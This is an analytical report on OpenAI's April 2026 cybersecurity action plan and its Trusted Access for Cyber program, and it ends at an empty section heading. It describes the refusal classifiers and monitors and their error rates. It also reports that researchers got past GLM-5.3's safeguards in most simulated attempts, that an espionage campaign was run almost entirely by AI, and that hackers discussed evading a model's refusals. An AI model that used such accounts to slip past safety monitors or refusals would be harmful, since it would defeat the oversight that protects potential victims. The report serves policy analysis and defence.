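# OpenAI's "Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age" action plan of April 2026

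## What OpenAI published and the access program behind it

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published at the end of April 2026, is a nine-page plan for giving the people who defend computer systems wide access to AI models with strong security skills. OpenAI's main commitment is to open Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a program it started in February, to federal, state and local governments. People and organizations that join TAC show who they are and what they do, and get models that refuse fewer security requests than the public versions. Three weeks before the plan appeared, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced a model with security skills that only a limited group of organizations could use.

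### The document and its date

The plan is a policy paper in which OpenAI reports no test results and names none of its security models. It opens with a one-page introduction signed by Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, followed by a page on the state of the threat, five pages on five "pillars", and a closing page. The pillars range from access for defenders to security advice for ordinary ChatGPT users. Baker writes that conversations with security experts in federal and state government and in large companies informed the plan, but she does not identify the experts. Some of the press called the plan a roadmap.

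OpenAI's web page for *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is dated April 29, 2026, and filed under Global Affairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* attributes the plan to the Global Affairs team and dates it April 30. The earlier date is better supported, because Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) covered the plan on April 29 and the Infosecurity Magazine article is imprecise about another date. It says OpenAI released a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, "a few days" before the plan, but the gap was about two weeks.

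### Why a public model refuses security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner never allowed, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

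OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) includes a case that shows how these fit together. In December 2025 Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, was studying React2Shell, a critical vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The React team had disclosed it the week before. MacPherson first gave an OpenAI model the patch and asked which flaw it repaired. That failed, and so did a larger number of varied prompts. He then had the model set up a test copy of the software, reason about possible ways in, and feed the software malformed input to see what broke (fuzzing). The software behaved in ways he had not expected, and within a week he had found previously unknown vulnerabilities. He reported them privately to the React team, which published three vulnerabilities on December 11.

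An attacker could have taken every one of those steps except the last. Security skills are called dual-use because the same knowledge can be used to find a flaw for repair or for a break-in. The wording of a request seldom shows which purpose the user has. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to write a patch or from a thief who has copied someone else's program. The model is given the code and the request, but not the identity of the code's owner.

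OpenAI grades cybersecurity requests by risk. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model released in February, defines low-risk dual use as legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, automated hunting for vulnerabilities and large-scale scanning, provided they involve no data theft, malware deployment or destruction. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or running malicious software on other people's systems. Penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their own networks, work largely in the high-risk dual-use grade, as do many people who analyze malware or imitate known attackers to test whether they are detected. Refusing high-risk dual-use requests in a public model therefore also blocks legitimate work by a good part of the security profession.

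Two separate mechanisms produce the refusals, one of which is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to comply fully with low-risk requests, to refuse or defuse harmful ones, and to "safe-complete" high-risk dual-use requests, which means giving the most useful answer it can while leaving out the dangerous part.

The other mechanism uses classifiers, programs outside the model that sort text into categories. A fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower monitor, which is a reasoning model, assigns the material a grade. OpenAI can then block the answer, count the incident against the account, or send it to a human reviewer. In the early months, OpenAI also sent suspicious traffic to an older and weaker model, GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*, its help page for developers.

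These classifiers raise many false alarms. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on difficult examples that security experts had labelled by hand. The monitor caught 77.8% of the high-risk and harmful user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were high-risk or harmful. Among the model's responses, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI had built the test set from earlier failures and borderline cases, so these rates will not carry over to everyday traffic. Still, the company wrote that it had deliberately accepted blocking some harmless work to catch more dangerous work. Much of this blocking affects defenders, because their ordinary requests look the most like an attacker's.

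*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), published a week after the plan, shows both mechanisms at work on a single request. The request was for a working exploit of React2Shell, the flaw MacPherson had been studying, along with written documentation. On the public version of GPT-5.5, the classifiers might trigger a notice of possible cybersecurity risk and a pointer to TAC, or the model itself might decline to write the exploit and offer other help, such as a scanner for affected versions or detection rules. For a TAC member, the model wrote the exploit and the documentation, and tested both the vulnerable server and the attack on it.

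### Trusted Access for Cyber from February to April 2026

OpenAI first promised a program of this kind in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025). Its models had been improving quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. On December 18, OpenAI announced a small, invitation-only pilot for professionals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities responsibly and for organizations with a clear security purpose.

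OpenAI launched TAC on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's own set of rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to running attacks at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits" this level, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

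The program had three ways in:

- Individuals could verify their identity online. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, described the check as a photograph of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes.
- Businesses could ask their OpenAI representative for access on behalf of a whole team.
- Researchers and teams that needed still more permissive models could express interest in a part of the program that remained by invitation.

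OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams using its models on defensive work. It still prohibited program members from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and conducting destructive or unauthorized testing. Members who repeatedly asked for help with harmful actions could lose access.

TAC's aims in February were fairly modest. It was partly a remedy for false alarms, since users whose accounts the classifiers had wrongly flagged could join to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote on its help page that it hoped very few people would need to. Individuals had been able to use the identity check since February, but some of the coverage in April described TAC as closed to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it invite-only, and Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, a report for CNN, wrote that until recently it had served a select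 group of partners. Those descriptions fit only the part of TAC that offered the most permissive models.

On April 14, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was scaling TAC up to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It did not say how many it had already admitted. It added more tiers for users willing to prove that they were security defenders, and offered the highest tiers a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

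GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of the general model GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained further for security work. It refuses less and has abilities that the standard version lacks. OpenAI's main example was binary reverse engineering. A binary is the set of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the readable source code programmers write. Vendors often sell only the binary, and criminals do not publish the source of their malware, so an analyst who can work from the binary alone can examine a lot of software that they otherwise couldn't study.

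Ordinary TAC members use the same models as everyone else, with classifiers that interrupt them less. GPT-5.4-Cyber also differs in its training, the other mechanism of refusal, so OpenAI was more careful with it. The first users were vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Existing members had to apply separately, and Willison noted that the application was a Google form. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict the model's use under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which it keeps no record of a customer's requests, especially for customers who reach its models through another company's platform. In those cases, OpenAI may know little about the user or the purpose of a request.

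Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 organizations that had signed up to support the effort. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others were large technology and security companies. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Anthropic's restricted program. The list contained no hospital, water utility or local government. OpenAI did give GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

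The following week, on Tuesday, April 21, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defense practitioners, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. The exact date comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. Most attendees oversaw day-to-day security tasks. Baker later told CNN about a hands-on workshop in Washington, apparently the same event, with people from the Pentagon, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the military research agency DARPA.

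Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the audience on April 21 that the company's approach would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. Baker said she hoped government departments would help identify the most important uses and build channels for sharing threat intelligence. Both ideas reappeared in the plan eight days later. A source told Axios that government applicants were already undergoing the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI was also working with state governments on access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and starting briefings that week for the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). In the plan, OpenAI therefore put in writing, and widened, work with governments that it had already begun.

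### April 2026 in order

The plan came out within days of news about GPT-5.5-Cyber. On April 30 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would begin giving the model to "critical cyber defenders in the next few days", in a post that Neowin reproduced. He gave no technical details, as Techzine's *OpenAI prepares GPT-5.5-Cyber for trusted security researchers* pointed out. Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) covered the model and the plan as one story, though the plan does not mention GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released the model as a limited preview on May 7, saying it had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

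The table begins with the announcement in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the closed group allowed to use it | Anthropic |
| April 9 | Axios reports that OpenAI is planning a cybersecurity product | Axios |
| April 14 | OpenAI adds tiers to TAC and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI |
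| April 16 | OpenAI names 17 supporting organizations | OpenAI |
| April 21 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal practitioners in Washington | Axios |
| About April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, two weeks before its post of May 7 | OpenAI |
| April 29 | OpenAI publishes the plan, by its own date (April 30 in Infosecurity Magazine) | OpenAI |
| April 30 | Altman announces GPT-5.5-Cyber | Neowin |

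## What the plan promises and what it asks of others

OpenAI gives a time for only two of the plan's promises, the expansion of TAC and new security features for ChatGPT accounts, and both times it says "in the coming days". The rest of the five pillars consists of undated aims, descriptions of work already under way, and things OpenAI would like governments or other AI companies to do.

| Pillar | Promised "in the coming days" | Intended, without a date | Already under way | Asked of government or other labs |
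|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Democratizing cyber defense | Open TAC to government users; give priority to companies that protect many others | Reach small operators through intermediaries; extend TAC to allies | TAC and its tiers | None |
| 2. Coordinating government and industry | None | Support faster exchange of abuse data between labs | First steps toward shared channels | Government: agree on the threats, share intelligence faster, help choose priority sectors, lead a real-time hub. Labs: exchange signs of abuse |
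| 3. Securing frontier cyber capabilities | None | None | Tighter internal controls, watch on insiders, outside stress tests, support for open-source maintainers | None |
| 4. Visibility and control in deployment | None | Ask more of users as models become more permissive; tighten access if risk grows | Refusals, classifiers, later review of usage | None |
| 5. Helping users protect themselves | New security features for ChatGPT accounts | More tools and guidance for households, older people and small businesses | Scam checks in ChatGPT | None |

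A few of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI phrases much of the plan as "we are strengthening" or "we are investing", without giving a start date or saying when the work would be complete. Such statements appear here as work under way.

The plan contains no budget, no target for the number of users, and no way for anyone outside OpenAI to check its progress. It doesn't mention the TAC membership goals OpenAI had set two weeks earlier, or the $10 million in credits. OpenAI committed money on a larger scale only in September, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support.

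### Wider access, in four directions

The first pillar covers TAC, which sorts users into tiers by how far OpenAI trusts them, what their work requires and how much their defensive work would help others. The lowest tier is for ordinary users who want to make their own code safer, and the highest is for organizations that can protect many others. OpenAI says vetting, monitoring and limits on use should get stricter as a model becomes more powerful or more permissive.

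An example that OpenAI published on May 7 illustrates how the tiers differ. The request was to try an exploit on a live server by running a harmless command that reports the machine's operating system. The version of GPT-5.5 for TAC members declined and offered to check whether the user's own systems had the flaw. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to list targets from the web address, attack them and record the responses, then ran it successfully against a practice server. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only with stronger verification and closer control of the account.

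In the plan, OpenAI says it will expand TAC in four directions:

- Government defenders at every level. OpenAI is "creating pathways" for federal, state and local bodies, which includes opening TAC to government users and giving them technical support suited to their work. The work it has in mind runs from national security at one end to everyday services at the other, such as public health, emergency response, benefit payments and the infrastructure of a single town.
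- Industry that protects many others. Companies come first if their defensive work can protect thousands or millions of people further down the line. Examples are security platforms, the largest cloud companies, infrastructure operators and those who guard the software supply chain. Among sectors, finance comes first.
- Small infrastructure operators, through intermediaries. Many smaller hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities cannot run these models themselves. OpenAI intends to reach them through managed security providers, sector organizations, large security vendors and programs that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, supports.
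- Allies. OpenAI intends to expand TAC "over time" with democratic allies and partners.

The plan introduces all four items with the phrase "in the coming days," but an expansion to allies "over time" would take longer than that, and "intend" is a weak commitment to the small operators. The most definite step for government is opening TAC to government users, but the plan doesn't state when a town's IT department could apply or what access would cost.

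Part of the expansion had also begun. OpenAI had briefed state and Five Eyes governments in April, and some banks had already signed up.

The plan mentions national security missions only as one end of the range of government work and proposes no separate program for them. By August 2026, OpenAI had additional contract terms for what it called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. The terms cover defensive work on an approved government mission or on government-validated infrastructure, and they rule out offensive operations. Contractors and security vendors may use this access only for the approved government work, and nobody may pass it on to customers.

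OpenAI's own rules initially limited how intermediaries could use its models to help small operators. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page current in June 2026, said members could use TAC only for internal security work by their own approved staff. They could not resell it, build it into a product or extend it to customers. At most, a managed security provider could have its own staff examine a water utility's system with the utility's permission. A vendor could not add the model to the monitoring software the utility already used, although that would be the easiest way for a small operator to benefit. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed this in late June, nearly eight weeks after the plan, with a partner program that lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with TAC in their products and services.

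### Coordination, mostly as requests

In the second pillar, OpenAI argues that access alone is not enough, because governments, companies and AI labs also need a shared understanding of the threat. Of the plan's pillars, this is the one OpenAI is least able to carry out on its own.

The plan asks governments to "validate" two risks. The long-term risk is that competitors in hostile countries will quickly copy the abilities of American models. The near-term risk is that attackers already spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms, so no single company sees all of it. The word "validate" shows that OpenAI is asking governments to confirm a view it already holds, and that view supports its case for wide access.

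OpenAI also asks for faster exchange of intelligence about attackers, their tools and targets, and how they get around safeguards. It says it would use this information to detect misuse earlier, adjust its safeguards and direct defenders to the most urgent threats. It does not say what it would share in return, or how quickly. It also wants government to help choose the federal missions, infrastructure sectors, state and local systems, and supply-chain risks where the models could do the most good.

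OpenAI would rather use existing channels for cyber defense and incident response than replace them. It suggests only one new institution, a real-time coordination hub where AI companies, cloud companies and others would share threat information and put urgent fixes in place. OpenAI says government "can take the lead" in setting it up, but does not say which agency would do so, who would pay, or whether companies would have to take part.

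The plan asks other labs to share live information, such as patterns of abuse, technical traces and the infrastructure attackers are using. They would share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies support, "or similar trusted mechanisms". This goes further than the work OpenAI described doing there in December 2025, which was building a shared understanding of how attackers might use AI. Anthropic is also a member, so OpenAI is asking for help from a company whose approach to access it criticizes, without naming it, on the plan's opening page.

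### Security inside OpenAI

The third pillar is protecting the models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model where OpenAI can't monitor it. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. OpenAI lists four defenses against both: tighter access controls, separation of sensitive systems, closer monitoring, and checks on the software and hardware it buys. It is also guarding against insiders by limiting staff to the information they need, looking for unusual behavior, and keeping records that investigators could use. It also wants to support the maintainers of the open-source software that its own systems and everyone else's depend on.

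Little of this was new in April. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, an insider-risk program and outside specialists assigned to try to bypass all of its safeguards.

The plan comes closest to an outside check in a sentence about partnering with leading organizations to "independently stress test" OpenAI's security. Its example, an expanded partnership with Microsoft, is a poor one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports that Microsoft gets OpenAI's strongest models for security work, and in return its security team helps protect OpenAI's models, infrastructure and shared customers. This may well improve OpenAI's defenses, but Microsoft is badly placed to evaluate defenses it helps run. OpenAI also does not commit to publishing what any tester finds.

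If a company doesn't publish what it has done, outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made from 2023 onward, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83.3% against an average of 53%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies, not including OpenAI, scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with good security that disclosed nothing about it would score the same as a careless one.

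### What users owe and what OpenAI can take back

OpenAI's fourth pillar is the "controlled" half of controlled acceleration. As access becomes more permissive, it writes, five kinds of obligation should increase:

- proof of identity
- legal attestations, in which users formally vouch for facts such as the purpose of their work
- baseline security commitments
- reporting of abuse
- monitoring

The plan does not specify which tier carries which obligation. The August version of the contract for organizations in TAC is more specific. An organization guarantees that its application is true and must tell OpenAI of any material change. It is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately. If a third party claims damages because someone used those credentials to break the TAC terms, the organization covers OpenAI's costs. The usual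 limits on the organization's liability don't apply, so a small nonprofit would have to think hard about this clause. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to it are exempt.

The day after the plan came out, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) also required individual members with access to the most permissive models to turn on a stricter form of login from June 1. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. From September 1, OpenAI required hardware passkeys for its most advanced security models, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

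OpenAI can also restrict users after it has granted them access. It can block more requests, add extra steps for particular accounts, reduce quotas, make users prove their identity again, move them to a lower tier or remove their access. To decide when to do this, it reviews past activity and compares it with intelligence about known attackers. This review is meant to catch what the checks before access missed, including genuine members' accounts that someone else has taken over.

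OpenAI writes in the plan that safeguards must adapt "quickly, proportionately, and based on evidence", but the contract lets it take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund. Neither document contains a threshold for action or a way to appeal, which matters to a hospital or bank that has built its defenses around the tool. OpenAI also cannot recall an exploit that a user obtained before losing access.

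### Scam checks and account security

The last pillar concerns ordinary ChatGPT users, who can ask for help with suspicious messages, weak passwords or the aftermath of a fraud. OpenAI writes that people already send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

The plan links to the source of this figure, OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from late September 2025. In it, Jack Stubbs, a threat investigator at the company, puts scam checks at "around 15 million messages per month, globally". About seven months later, OpenAI repeated the figure in the plan in the present tense and changed "around" to "over". OpenAI did not explain in the newsletter how it identified or counted the messages.

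United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives ChatGPT's daily message count for mid-2025 in its title. At that rate, the 15 million scam checks a month were about one message in 5,000. The number of people who sent them is unknown, since one person may ask several times about the same text.

The figure also doesn't show how often ChatGPT was right. In OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the company's investigators report that they had seen the model help people correctly recognize scams from every fraud network they described, but they don't count the times it failed. Research on other collections of messages has found very different error rates. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, gathered 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit and tested how well several language models could tell scam texts from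 harmless ones. At worst, the models flagged 60.2% of harmless texts as scams and missed 18.8% of scams. Detection tools did worst on scams that try to start a conversation, such as fake job offers and romance approaches, and reports of those were growing faster than reports of scams with a malicious link.

Two commercial models did much better in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), with accuracies of 97% and 87%, although Google's Gemini still labelled 351 harmless messages as scams. Accuracy varies too widely to work out from a message count how many of the 15 million answers were correct.

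OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. The newsletter leaves out the "up to". The estimate is decent evidence of demand for help spotting scams, though the ratio depends on how much of the scammers' use OpenAI detects. Demand was weakest among older Americans, a group the plan singles out for protection. In a survey quoted in the newsletter, 16% of them had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36% of all adults.

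The second promise for "the coming days" belongs to this pillar, and OpenAI kept it within a day. Advanced Account Security, an optional setting, replaces the password with a passkey or a physical security key. It shortens login sessions, sends an alert when someone logs in, and keeps the user's conversations out of model training. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who controls someone's email could use it to get in. The drawback is that OpenAI's support staff cannot restore the account of a user who has lost every key.

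OpenAI designed the setting for people at higher risk, such as journalists, elected officials and dissidents, and for anyone else who wants the strongest protection. But the plan promises it directly after a sentence about households, parents, older people and small businesses without security staff. Many of them would be better off with a setting that is more forgiving of mistakes.

### What would count as keeping each promise

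Wang and colleagues recommend that a voluntary commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that the public be able to check it. They suggest, for example, that the company publish a report six months later, which for OpenAI's plan would have been the end of October 2026. The report should also identify what the company did that it would not have done without the commitment. OpenAI set no such tests, so readers have to derive them from the wording of its promises.

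OpenAI would meet its commitment on government access if federal, state and local bodies had working TAC accounts opened after April 29. Briefings and invitations to apply would not be enough. On a generous reading of "in the coming days", the first accounts should have existed by mid-May. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026) makes a broader offer, to approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue, which can also be judged by how many entities have access and use it.

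The promise to give priority to certain industries is so loose that OpenAI could hardly break it. A fair test is whether the protection reaches the customers of the companies OpenAI gives access to, since a security vendor that uses the model only on its own code protects its customers much less directly. For small operators, the test is whether a rural hospital or a water utility has learned of a flaw through an intermediary and fixed it. A count of partner products would show only that such operators could be reached this way. For allies, at least one foreign defender would have to be using the models. OpenAI set no date for this, so only a complete lack of progress would break the promise.

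OpenAI cannot carry out the plan's coordination pillar alone, and it would not be at fault if there were no government hub, but it does control what it shares. The best evidence that it had done its part would come from another lab or an agency that had received a warning from OpenAI and acted on it in time.

On its own security, OpenAI would need to show a record free of serious unauthorized access and publish at least the main findings of an assessment by testers who have no part in its defenses. The record alone is weak evidence, because a careful intruder leaves few traces. On control after launch, OpenAI would need to report how many members it has downgraded or removed, how long it took to notice them, and how many it cut off by mistake. If it has never used these controls, that could mean either that nobody abused the models or that OpenAI did not notice.

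The date alone is enough to show that OpenAI kept its account security promise. To show progress on the wider aim of protecting households, OpenAI would have to publish how many people have turned the setting on and how often ChatGPT's answers about scams are wrong.

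## OpenAI's case for wide access among vetted defenders

OpenAI gives its reasons for these promises in the plan's introduction, its page on the threat and its closing page. Put in order, and in their strongest form, they are:

1. Attackers already gain from AI models well below the best. These models help them write phishing messages, scout targets, develop malware and avoid detection, and many of the systems they attack are old, poorly patched or insecure by design.
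2. The best models' security skills will spread beyond the few American companies that have them now, because techniques travel, competitors adapt and freely available models improve.
3. Defenders are numerous and mostly small. Besides federal agencies, banks and cloud companies, they include hospitals, school districts, water utilities and towns.
4. A short list of approved users leaves most of these defenders without the best tools, and criminals go on using whatever else they can get.
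5. Therefore AI companies should equip vetted defenders faster than attackers can adapt.

Besides these four premises, the argument depends on two claims, that the lead over attackers is short and that defenders can turn access into fixes before that lead ends. If the skills took ten years to spread, OpenAI could start with a short list of defenders and lengthen it gradually with little harm. If small defenders could do little with the models, giving them access quickly would not help. OpenAI makes both claims only briefly. It calls the lead "temporary" without estimating its length, and writes that it is "confident" AI can shift the balance toward defense.

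### Controlled acceleration

OpenAI calls its policy controlled acceleration. It means giving trusted defenders advanced models quickly, while keeping the safeguards, monitoring and power to intervene that OpenAI needs to stop misuse. The plan presents this as a middle course between unrestricted release and limiting access to a small approved group.

Unrestricted release would give attackers the same capabilities as everyone else. The least restricted form is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI wants to keep the controls that a developer loses by releasing such a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove the safeguards.

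The Chinese company Z.ai chose open release for its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then released them. Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch, write that Z.ai wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams instead of staying with a few companies. OpenAI makes nearly the same argument for wide access, so the two companies differ mainly over controls. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier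 open-weight models.

OpenAI objects to limiting access to a small approved group because that would protect too few people and because of who would have the power to choose. Baker told CNN, as Gold reported, that OpenAI should not be among the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools and that they should not be reserved for the Fortune 50. Two weeks earlier, when it expanded TAC, OpenAI had written that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said access should depend on "clear, objective criteria", such as proof of identity and the know-your-customer checks that banks use, and it intended to automate more of these decisions over time. It reasoned that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

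This principle works fairly well at the lower tiers, where an identity check decides most cases. It works less well at the higher tiers, where someone at OpenAI must also judge how far a company's work will protect others. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it first offered the model to only a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic likewise gave Claude Mythos Preview to a closed group. Both companies therefore start their most sensitive models with a small group of users, and they disagree largely about how fast that group should grow.

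### How long the lead lasts

Researchers usually estimate closed models' lead by finding out when they first performed as well as the best open-weight model. Attackers can also misuse closed models, but no company can refuse them access to an open-weight model.

On October 16, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a security version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of different tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with earlier closed models. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April, scored 162 and 165. The best closed models had since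 reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

OpenAI published the plan at the end of April 2026. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months, one would have matched the frontier models of that time around November 2026. This estimate is only an illustration, because it uses a gap measured in October for models from April.

A later test suggests that it was not far off. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June. If the result holds more generally, open-weight models had passed the April frontier by November.

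The length of the gap depends on which dates are used. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, was the first model on Mantell and Stewart's list to score above 160. The gap between that announcement and the planned August release was less than five months.

AISI also compares models by release date. In its July study, it gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some suitable for a data analyst to some only for experts. It also had them attack simulated networks. The network it describes in most detail has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released just under seven months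 earlier on the networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The networks have no human defenders who fight back, so the results are limited evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company, though this matters less when comparing two models. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for security work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

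The size of the gap depends even more on the test than on the dates chosen. According to Z.ai figures reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving no gap on that test. For general AI ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3, and Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January. None of these estimates for 2026 is longer than seven months, so OpenAI was right to call the lead short.

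For many defenders the useful time was even shorter, because it began when they got access rather than at the model's release. Security vendors could not build GPT-5.5 into their products until late June. If an open-weight model matched it around November, their customers had at most four to five months.

In December, AISI found that the gap between closed and openly available models had stayed roughly the same since July, even as the open models became more skilled. A defender who always has the newest closed model may therefore stay about half a year ahead indefinitely. But any particular skill, such as building a complete exploit without human help, eventually becomes available to everyone, and every system still unrepaired is then exposed to it.

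### What attackers have done with AI

There is less evidence about attacks than about what the models can do. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, mentions that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous AI in a mid-August campaign against several government organizations in one Asian country. It also cites a large espionage campaign, conducted almost entirely by AI, that Anthropic reported in the fall of 2025. That campaign came months before Mythos Preview, so it is good evidence for OpenAI's premise that attackers don't need the best models.

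In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that a model below the frontier could matter so much to criminals because an AI agent could help with many of their tasks at once, and no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy. Someone who runs the model privately also has no provider monitoring them. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026), which is evidence of interest but not yet of an attack.

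Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the spread of these skills is a disaster. Earlier in the fall, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of skill by then and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public sign that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written on October 30, Lambert (2026) still largely defends the argument but admits to being nervous about it and wonders whether "fine" was the right word. The disclosures are hard to interpret because the count includes flaws found and reported by defenders as well as those found by attackers. If Lambert is right, the end of the lead will be harmful but survivable, and OpenAI's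 case for hurry is somewhat weaker.

### Turning access into fixes

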